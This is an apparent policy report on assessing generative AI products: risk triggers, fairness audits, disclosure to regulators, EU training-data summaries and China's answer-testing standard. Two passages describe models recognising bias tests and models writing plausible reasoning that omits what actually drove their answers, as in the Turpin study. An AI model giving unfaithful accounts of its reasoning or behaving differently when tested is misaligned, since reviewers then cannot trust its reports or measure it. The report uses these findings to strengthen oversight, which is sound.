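A questionnaire can catch an application whose features look harmless separately but are worrying together, such as a long memory, lonely users and a subscription that rewards daily use. It can also cover unintended uses. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to score its automated decision systems.

The weak point is how to weigh the risks against each other. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) assessed five commercial products, including Claude and Midjourney, against nine categories of risk. They chose not to give numerical scores because, without data on actual harm, the weights mostly reflect the scorer's own opinions. They used a table of yes-or-no answers instead, but admit that it gives a remote danger the same weight as a likely one.

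A crude summary may be good enough in a document designed for buyers and regulators, but a score that decides whether the law applies gives developers a reason to skew their answers. Publishing the answers and having an official check forms at random, particularly those that score just below the threshold, would make this riskier for them.

### Thresholds for the model

The AI Act combines its list of uses with a computing threshold. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a very large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Some US laws on frontier models also use computing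 power as a criterion.

Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and another two trillion tokens would put it over.

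This trigger leaves little to argue about, and it catches the most expensive models before anyone knows their uses. But computing power is a poor guide to who will use an application or how. A small model can give terrible advice to a suicidal person. A developer can also deliberately stay under the threshold, for instance by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The Commission can limit this by designating models below the threshold that are just as capable as those above it.

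Directly testing a capability, such as how well a model persuades people, would be closer to the actual concern. But the result depends on how hard the testers try, and a developer who wants a low result has little reason to try hard.

### A companion chatbot under all four

Suppose a company in Lisbon plans a chatbot that offers emotional support to adults. It would run on a rented model, communicate by text and remember earlier conversations. The main worry is that some users will come to depend on it, or that it will respond badly when someone turns to it in a crisis.

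This version would not be high-risk under the EU's list of uses, Annex III, which doesn't include companionship. The list does include emotion recognition, but the Act defines that as inferring feelings from biometric data, which excludes the content of typed messages. The company would still have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and it couldn't use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm.

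A chatbot with a voice mode becomes high-risk if it infers sadness from a user's tone of voice, and because such a system is biometric, the company may need an outside certifier. The same applies to inferring feelings from heart rate through a smartwatch. *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, published by heise online, predicts that this example from the draft will cause debate in the industry. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that a company can't avoid the rule by calling an emotion an "attitude".

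Even then, the company would not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment to sell the app to consumers, but a public health service that offered the same app to patients would.

The rules that apply also depend on how the company advertises the chatbot. If it claims that the chatbot treats depression, the chatbot is probably a medical device, which would make it subject to the rules for regulated products. Advertising it as "emotional support" avoids those rules, although a depressed user may not notice the difference between support and treatment.

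China's list of effects is closer to the real worry because it includes systems that strongly affect people's emotions. It covers the chatbot if a phone app can count as "human–machine integration", which remains unclear, and if the committee considers the chatbot's effect strong enough.

The result of a questionnaire would depend on who fills it in. A questionnaire might multiply severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5, and require a full assessment for scores of 10 or more. A company that rated emotional dependence at 4 for severity and 2 for likelihood would get 8 and could launch without a full assessment. A psychologist who agreed on severity but rated the likelihood at 3 would get 12, so the assessment would be required.

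The computing threshold is unrelated to the app's design. If the model the Lisbon company rents is above the threshold, the model's developer has duties but the company doesn't. If the model is below it, neither has duties. The company may not even know the computing figure that decides this.

So the ordinary text version, which could reach millions of lonely people, is the most likely to avoid an assessment in Europe. The simplest fix would be to list sustained emotional support as a high-risk use. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, and companionship doesn't fit easily into any of them.

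### Changes that should reopen an assessment

Generative applications change constantly, so a trigger that applies only at launch misses later changes. EU law requires a new conformity check after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original check and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. That definition suits a machine better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's maker can plan regular model updates without knowing how the updated models will behave.

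A more practical test is whether the change makes an answer in the original assessment untrue. For the Lisbon chatbot, it would work like this:

| Change | Why it matters | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Replies to people in distress may change while the app looks the same | Repeat the crisis tests, and reopen the rest if the results get worse |
| Opening the app to teenagers | The original study considered only adults | Everything |
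| Voice mode | The app may start inferring feelings from tone | Legal classification and privacy |
| Access to email or payments | Bad advice can become a bad action | Security and human oversight |
| Unprompted messages to users | They may encourage dependence | Effects on heavy users |
| Sale to employers as a staff benefit | Managers may learn about workers' mental health | Privacy, and whether the use is legal at all |

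The case in the last row can make a permitted product illegal. The AI Act bans inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, so a voice mode that is lawful for consumers could be illegal in an office.

A new colour scheme or a corrected spelling mistake shouldn't reopen the assessment. But the company needs to know when its supplier replaces the underlying model, so its contract should require advance notice.

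### How wide should the net be?

People who favour a narrow scope worry that a broad one would overload reviewers. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and a panel that has to review every recipe generator will have less time for companion chatbots. The EU had to postpone even its limited list of high-risk uses. Fixed costs also hit small firms hardest, and a company that considers the form pointless will probably fill it in carelessly.

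One argument for a broad scope is that developers are poor judges of their own risks. In the facial recognition study, developers who hadn't seen the classifications rated most uses as only slightly or moderately risky for society, although GPT-4 had classified 55% of the uses as high-risk or prohibited. A narrow list also protects people only from harms that lawmakers understood when they wrote it, and popular products can quickly appear outside it, as companion chatbots did.

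Much of this disagreement goes away if the law separates initial screening from full assessment and outside review. A two-page screening form costs little, so it can cover every generative application offered to the public, with questions about uses, users and likely effects. Full assessments and expert panels are expensive and should be limited to applications that the form flags or that appear on a use list. The scheme would still depend on honest answers, so an official should check a random sample of the forms that report no serious risk.

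## How can reviewers tell whether training data are fair?

Rules such as China's, which ask only for "reasonable" selection criteria, leave reviewers to work out what fair training data are.

"Fair data" can mean three things: that the data contain enough material by and about a group, that they describe the group without prejudice, or that the resulting system treats the group's members like everyone else. Reviewers should check all three, because meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others.

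For example, the makers of C4, an older collection of web pages, removed every page that contained a word from a block list. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared the collection with and without this filter. Its counts imply that the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that software had identified as African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The filter also removed many texts that reinforced stereotypes about the dialect's speakers, so the remaining collection was less prejudiced about them but contained a smaller share of text in their dialect.

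Neither result is enough to predict how a model trained on C4 would treat them. Tuning can add a bias that was not in the data or suppress one that was, so reviewers need to examine both the data and the finished system.

### A data review, step by step

A panel reviewing the homework chatbot for twelve-year-olds from the earlier example would start with the sources and selection rules. The developer should list where the text came from, who wrote it, how much each source contributed and why the team chose it. Smith and colleagues recommend recording this in a datasheet, a standard document on a dataset's origin and limits, and warn against choosing sources for convenience. Researchers have often used Reddit and Twitter because these sites were easy to copy from, without knowing whom that left out.

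The panel should then draw a random sample of documents itself, since a developer could pick flattering ones. If 1% of 10,000 randomly chosen documents are in Spanish, the true share is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, whether the collection holds a million documents or 50 billion.

Reviewers also need to search specifically for text from small groups. In 12 training collections, Deas and colleagues found African American English in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, except in one set of educational pages, which had even less. At 0.007%, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 50% chance of containing none in the dialect. Software can search for likely examples, but people still have to read some of them. Native speakers checked C4 texts that the team's software had rated at least 90% likely to be in the dialect, and found features of it in only 23%. Many of the false matches were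 lists of search terms and artists' names.

Reviewers then compare the data with a reference population, which should be the people the system is for. For the homework chatbot, that means pupils rather than internet users. The comparison is only a rough guide because it sets a share of documents against a share of people. Over 30 million people, roughly 9% of the US population, speak African American English, but they also write plenty of standard English. A low share of African American English in the data is therefore a reason to test the chatbot on its speakers, not proof of unfairness.

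The panel should also ask what each filter removed, and read some of the discarded texts. Of the 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans. A language filter can do this without anyone intending it, because it keeps pages that score highly as English, and dialect tends to score lower.

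People who label data or rank a model's answers bring their own judgement, so the panel needs to know who they were, what instructions they had and how often they agreed. In C4, three native speakers judged that about a quarter of the African American English texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed no better than chance, so the figure suggests a problem without measuring it precisely. Instructions can also build in assumptions. For instance, if the only labels are "he" and "she", annotators can't record anyone else.

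Some gaps will remain. Everyday conversation in a dialect rarely exists online as text, and collecting more of it without the speakers' consent can harm them. In such cases the developer should describe the gap and rule out the uses that it makes unsafe. For example, the homework chatbot might explain fractions to a child who writes in dialect, but not grade that child's essays.

### The output test

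To test the finished system, reviewers take a realistic prompt, change only the group it names, and compare the answers. A hiring assistant might receive the same CV under two names. Before starting, they must define a favourable answer, such as a recommendation to interview the candidate. The gap is then:

gap = P(favourable answer given group A) − P(favourable answer given group B)

If the assistant recommends interviews for 50% of the CVs in group A and 45% of those in group B, the gap is five percentage points. The number of prompts needed to detect a gap of this size in each group is:

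n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

This formula treats the two groups of prompts as unrelated. Reviewers usually need fewer prompts if they use matched pairs, because most of the variation between CVs cancels out. If the two versions of a CV get different answers in 12% of pairs, about 370 pairs are enough to detect the same five-point gap.

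The prompts should describe many different cases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that a test with six cases can't give strong evidence, however often researchers repeat it. Even if all six cases favoured the same group, chance would produce that result about 3% of the time, which isn't convincing when researchers are comparing several groups at once.

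Reviewers also have to measure how often a model changes its answer to the same prompt. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports that five models acting as clinical agents did this between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time.

A high rate of changed answers can be mostly noise. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases, each in a male and a female version. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super gave the two versions different ratings in 43.8% of pairs, but the differences went in both directions almost equally often. When the researchers removed the name, age and gender, the ratings differed even more often.

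DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in only 12% of pairs, but in those it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, a gap of roughly four percentage points across all pairs. Without the personal details, it changed its ratings just as often but no longer favoured either sex, so the direction of the changes was better evidence of bias than their number.

### What recent tests have found

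*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to three points, and four showed no clear gap.

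Gao and colleagues think changes in tuning may explain the reversal. If so, reviewers who checked only the training data would have missed it. A gap in favour of Black applicants also fails a test of equal treatment, so reviewers should look for gaps in both directions.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates side by side. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

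Their study also exposed weaknesses in this kind of test. When candidates differed only in their names, the models ranked them all equal and usually recognised the request as a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. Even then, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as belonging to any group did, so reviewers should vary the order. They should also plant an artificial bias in the results, as the researchers did, to check that their analysis can find it. The researchers' analysis reliably found large planted biases but not the smallest ones, so it could also have missed a small real bias.

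*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports less reassuring results from other prompts, tested on six models that anyone can download. The researchers varied the wording of job advertisements and stated the candidate's group outright. Some wordings lowered the models' scores for women, and others lowered them considerably for candidates who weren't White.

The evidence of bias is stronger for dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) translated 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English and had six downloadable models label each version as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two versions received different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Bad translations could explain some of this, so the researchers also translated the tweets back and set aside those whose label changed in the round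 trip. For Google's Gemma 3, this reduced the disagreement only from 15% to 13%. When a text was written in dialect, all six models were also more likely to continue it in standard English than in dialect.

The problem also occurs in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that all ten models tested linked dialect speakers with negative stereotypes, and that this bias affected decisions about them.

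Studies of health advice have produced conflicting results. Young and Matthews gave 17 models written cases about pain that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which the researchers either stated or implied through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. Pain ratings were nearly identical across groups, but the evidence on opioids was weaker. In one part of the study, the researchers couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

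Omar and colleagues found that nine models' recommendations differed greatly with the patient's social background, according to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They presented 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions that changed this background but not the medical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. The pain study didn't test sexuality, housing or income, which may explain part of the contrast. A good result for names or race therefore doesn't show that a model is fair to other groups, so reviewers should test the groups and tasks that matter for the product.

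### When fairness measures conflict

Outside paired tests, groups can have different base rates, which means the outcome is more common in one group than in another. For example, a model might flag patients who need urgent care, and that need might be more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who need urgent care | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 240 |
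| False alarms | 100 | 60 |
| Share of urgent patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-urgent patients flagged | 20% | 8.6% |

The model finds the same share of urgent patients in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But a patient who doesn't need urgent care is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. The developer can't equalise the last row without making one of the two rows above it unequal, unless the model makes no mistakes or finds no urgent patients.

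This conflict became famous in 2016 through COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts the dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the tool's developer. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both were right, and mathematicians and computer scientists then proved that when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can be calibrated and also have equal error rates.

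A reviewer can reasonably require the developer to choose a fairness measure before testing and justify it by the harm a mistake would cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives some guidance on this choice. If a screening tool only decides who gets a second look, the main danger is missing someone, so the share of missed cases should be equal across groups. If a tool helps decide whom to detain, false alarms matter more. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs calibrated scores.

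Two approaches partly avoid the conflict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes that scores be calibrated and that the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates across groups. A developer could also set a different cut-off for each group, but then two people with the same score might get different decisions. US law forbids using different cut-offs by race in employment tests.

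Base rates can't justify a gap in a paired test, because both versions describe the same case. The test should leave out cases in which the group is medically relevant, such as pregnancy. DeepSeek-V3.1 shows why reviewers need this test alongside the usual measures. Among patients it rated equally urgent, hospitals had admitted men and women at almost identical rates, so it was well calibrated. Yet it tended to rate a woman as less urgent than a man with the same symptoms, which a developer who reported only calibration would have hidden.

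Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of measures, however long, can certify a model as fair if the groups' data differ, because the model could still violate a measure that isn't on the list. They also show that approximate fairness is possible. A panel should therefore set the largest gap it will accept for a particular use rather than declare the whole model fair.

### Can anyone review trillions of words?

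One objection is that the data are too large to inspect. A person reading at normal speed without a break would need over 80,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens.

Reviewers can estimate what a collection contains without reading all of it. Deas and colleagues estimated the share of African American English in a collection of 48.6 billion documents from a sample of 38 million, with a margin of error of 0.005 percentage points. Software did the counting, and people read only about a thousand texts from C4 to check the results.

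An estimate's precision depends on how documents are sampled as well as how many. For another collection, the team sampled 176 million documents, but its estimate of 0.18% still had a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. The team had sampled whole files, and documents in the same file probably resembled one another. Reviewers would get a more precise result by drawing individual documents from across the collection.

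Even a good sample of the training data can miss a few dozen harmful pages, and developers often refuse the access needed to take one. Deas and colleagues couldn't examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3 for this reason. Testing outputs requires access only to the model, so a company that rents a model can still do it.

A panel can act on a gap without knowing its cause, which the test may not reveal. If the homework chatbot gives worse explanations to children who write in a second language, the panel can refuse approval until the developer fixes the problem, even if nobody can find the training documents that caused it.

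## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

Reviewers can check the training data and the finished system only if the developer gives them access to both. Regulators also need information to enforce the law, users need it to decide how far to trust a product, and the public needs it to object, investigate or sue.

### Four audiences

A child using the homework chatbot needs a few plain sentences on the screen rather than a 300-page test report. The child needs to know that the chatbot is a machine, that it sometimes gets fractions wrong, who can read their messages, and how to reach a teacher. UNESCO also has assessors state whether users can opt out of a system's output, challenge it or reverse it, which is information users can act on.

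"The chatbot can make mistakes" is a fair warning to a user, but a reviewer has to know which mistakes it makes, how often and with which children.

Regulators often get involved after something has gone wrong. They need dated records of which version was running, what the company knew and who approved the launch, as well as the legal power to demand more. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify the claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

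Members of the public want different information from developers. A novelist may want to know whether a company copied her website, which she could check in a list of crawled sites, but that list wouldn't help a parent who wonders whether the chatbot is safe. A company that writes one transparency report for everybody will probably serve none of these people well.

### What a reviewer needs

For the homework chatbot, the developer should give the panel seven things:

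- **Purpose.** Reviewers can't weigh the risks without knowing what the product is for and which uses the developer has ruled out.
- **Expected users.** A chatbot that works for confident readers of sixteen may confuse a child of twelve.
- **Data sources.** Reviewers need these, including any model the developer rents, to judge whether the data are fair.
- **Test results, including failures.** A chatbot that passes a test only half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so reviewers need every run.
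- **Known limits.** If the team never tested the chatbot in Polish, the panel can approve it for other languages only.
- **Access to the system.** This should be the version that will launch, with the same instructions and filters.
- **Plans for incidents.** Testing will miss something, so reviewers should know who can switch the chatbot off and whom the company will tell.

### Paper, queries and records

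Suppose the developer reports that the chatbot referred distressed children to a trusted adult in 98% of its tests. Reviewers who see only documents can ask whether the tests included children who write in a second language, but they can't verify the figure.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave very differently. Only the trained model, not more documentation, gives firm evidence of how the product will behave, so they consider black-box access, the right to send the model queries, the minimum for a meaningful audit.

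With that access, reviewers can write their own messages and count the dangerous replies. If they send 500 representative messages and get no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ 500), or 600 dangerous replies per 100,000 such messages.

Whether the chatbot passes then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. Suppose the panel tolerates a rate of 0.1%. If it presumes the product is safe, 500 clean replies give it no grounds to refuse approval. If the developer has to prove that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 clean replies. A law that requires approval should state which presumption applies, because the same evidence can lead to opposite decisions.

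Queries leave gaps, however. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that testers can't cover the vast range of possible inputs, so their results depend on how they prompt the model. When testers have only the public product, filters can also hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can keep the sample too small. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model.

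Internal records can reveal problems that would take years to find by querying a system. Cen and Alur retell the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. A reviewer with access to the ranking formula could have asked Facebook to justify the fivefold weight at the start.

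*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and gives very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions and a few internal documents, usually over weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between paperwork and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
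| 2 | Test logs, decision records, staff interviews and some training data, over months | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | All models, training data and relevant records, over years | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million a year |

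In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. For now, therefore, even a well-funded panel has to assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving it. However, a few leading companies have begun to let outside assessors work inside their organizations.

An ethics panel could reasonably aim for level 1 plus the test logs and decision records for the product under review. These would let the panel identify a developer that reports only its best run, without the expense of auditing the whole company. China's panels review projects before development, so they can examine only documents.

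### The EU's summary of training content

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train any new general-purpose model they offer in the EU. Free and open-source models are not exempt. Developers of older models have until August 2027.

Developers publish a summary of their training data using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They describe the types of content, the languages and the rough amount of text, images, sound and video. They name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. If they used their own crawlers (programs that copy web pages), they name them and list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content taken. Small firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers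 also state whether they used licensed material, their customers' data or the output of other models, and describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

Developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, the individual works or the names of the publishers that sold them licences. The size ranges are so broad that a developer that used 1 billion tokens of text can tick the same box as one that used 10 trillion. Developers also don't have to explain how they selected data for quality, so they could fail to mention a filter that discarded most text in a dialect.

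These omissions make some sense, because the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. But the European Commission also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse its data are, and the summary is poorly suited to that. The Lisbon company with the companion chatbot would learn that the model it rents was trained on some Portuguese text, but not how much.

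Compliance started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that the leading companies still had not published any. Open Future, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, suggested that developers were delaying until enforcement began in August 2026, each waiting for another to publish first.

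That explanation fits what followed. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the lab could find none. The count of 46 is preliminary, since one summary may legally cover several models.

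The lab grades each summary from A+ to F on transparency and on usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. One summary from Pleias, a French start-up, earned A+ on both. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+. DeepSeek-V4 got D+ on both. Large developers have more money for paperwork than Pleias, so a lack of resources doesn't explain their lower grades.

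In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so outsiders couldn't look up what it contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The template's wording is part of the problem. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that it was unclear whether the top 10% of domains meant 10% for each type of content or 10% overall.

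The lab also can't compare a summary with the data behind it, so a detailed but false summary might get a good grade.

The European Commission can check more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies, including some that had published no summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked developers of the most advanced models how much access they give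 outside evaluators. But it won't check whether a developer used a particular book, so the novelist may still have to go to court.

### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than training data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers gathered information on the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand, and companies could then clarify their practices.

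The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The overall average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, so this looks like a sharp decline. It is partly due to changes in method, because the 2025 edition covered a different set of companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter criteria for several indicators. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

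The index measures openness, not safety, and a company that discloses a lot for the index may disclose less elsewhere. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, yet the AI Accountability Lab couldn't find an EU summary for four of its Granite models. For reviewers, the most worrying result may be that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, since a model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

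### A model's account of itself

When a chatbot is asked why it gave an answer, its explanation usually sounds sensible, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and it may not match what actually produced the answer. This weakens the argument a developer might make that users and reviewers can simply ask the chatbot.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models a series of example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for a new question even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models write out far more reasoning before they answer, so reviewers have more to read, but that reasoning may still be incomplete.

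Reviewers should therefore treat an explanation as a claim to test. If the homework chatbot marks down an essay in dialect and gives weak structure as the reason, they can put the essay into standard English without changing its structure and have the chatbot mark it again. If the mark goes up, the explanation was incomplete.

### Secrets, security and candour

Developers have some good reasons to keep information from the public. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product. The panel needs to see a list of messages that make the homework chatbot give self-harm instructions, but publishing that list before the developer has fixed the problem would be dangerous. Publishing the panel's own test questions would let developers train for them.

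These reasons justify limiting who sees the file, but not withholding it from reviewers. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. Reviewers could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An expert pool adds a risk, because a reviewer may later join a competitor. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, and a review panel would need one too.

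Publishing whole assessments, as Canada's government does for its own systems, could also make them less candid. An employee who expects journalists and lawyers to read an assessment may change "lonely children could come to depend on this" to "we continue to strengthen user wellbeing". The vague EU summaries are consistent with this worry but don't prove it, since developers wrote them for publication and have no franker version to compare them with.

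The usual proposal is that developers give reviewers and regulators everything and the public a summary. Brundage and colleagues recommend something close to this, with the full audit report going to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a shortened or redacted version to everyone else. This works well if the developer doesn't control the public version, but the EU's experience suggests that developers who write their own summaries will say as little as they can. The panel should therefore write the summary, let the developer correct factual errors, and give a reason for every redaction, so that readers know whether information was withheld to protect a child, a trade secret or the company's reputation.

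## How are the values in a model's answers tested?

A homework chatbot can have fair training data and accurate paperwork and still tell a child something that the child's parents, the government or the chatbot's makers consider wrong. To judge the answers, reviewers need questions to ask, a way to mark the replies, and a pass mark. The most detailed official set of all three is in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

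The standard mainly targets services that must complete filing before launch. The "T" in its name marks it as recommended, but developers of these services have good reason to follow it. The drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which also take the test.

### The list of risks

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 risks, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
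|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breaches of privacy |
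| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or counselling |

Much of this list would look ordinary in any country. The most contested entries are in the first group, which lists harm to the national image under the same heading as terrorism.

That group also includes any other content that Chinese law prohibits, so it expands whenever the law prohibits more. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that a law on ethnic unity that took effect in 2026 forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. A chatbot's advice to a Tibetan family could therefore become a violation even if the standard's text stays the same.

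### Checks on the training data

Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a supplier, the developer samples its content. If more than 5% of the content contains any of the first 29 risks, the developer can't use the source. After collection, the developer samples again, then filters everything it has kept.

People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images, sound and video), and at least 96% must be clean. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, using keywords and models that sort text into categories, and at least 98% must pass.

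The 5% rule affects a model's values by excluding whole sources. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles count as harmful to China's image, the developer can't use the other 94% either, even those on unrelated subjects such as football. Developers must also combine foreign and domestic sources "reasonably", but the standard gives no ratio.

### The question banks

The developer builds three banks of test questions and should update them at least monthly.

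| Test | Smallest bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each sample |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The second covers only the first two groups, with at least 20 questions per risk. The third must include questions on China's political system, history, geography and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

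The third test is a good idea because a model could otherwise do well on the first two by refusing everything. But the developer can write the questions itself. "What is the National People's Congress?" and "Why can't voters remove the Communist Party?" both cover the political system, and a developer that fills the bank with questions like the first will easily keep its model's refusal rate below 5%.

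Independent questions would make this harder. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have started building a safety benchmark for AI models. This benchmark might eventually supply some independent questions.

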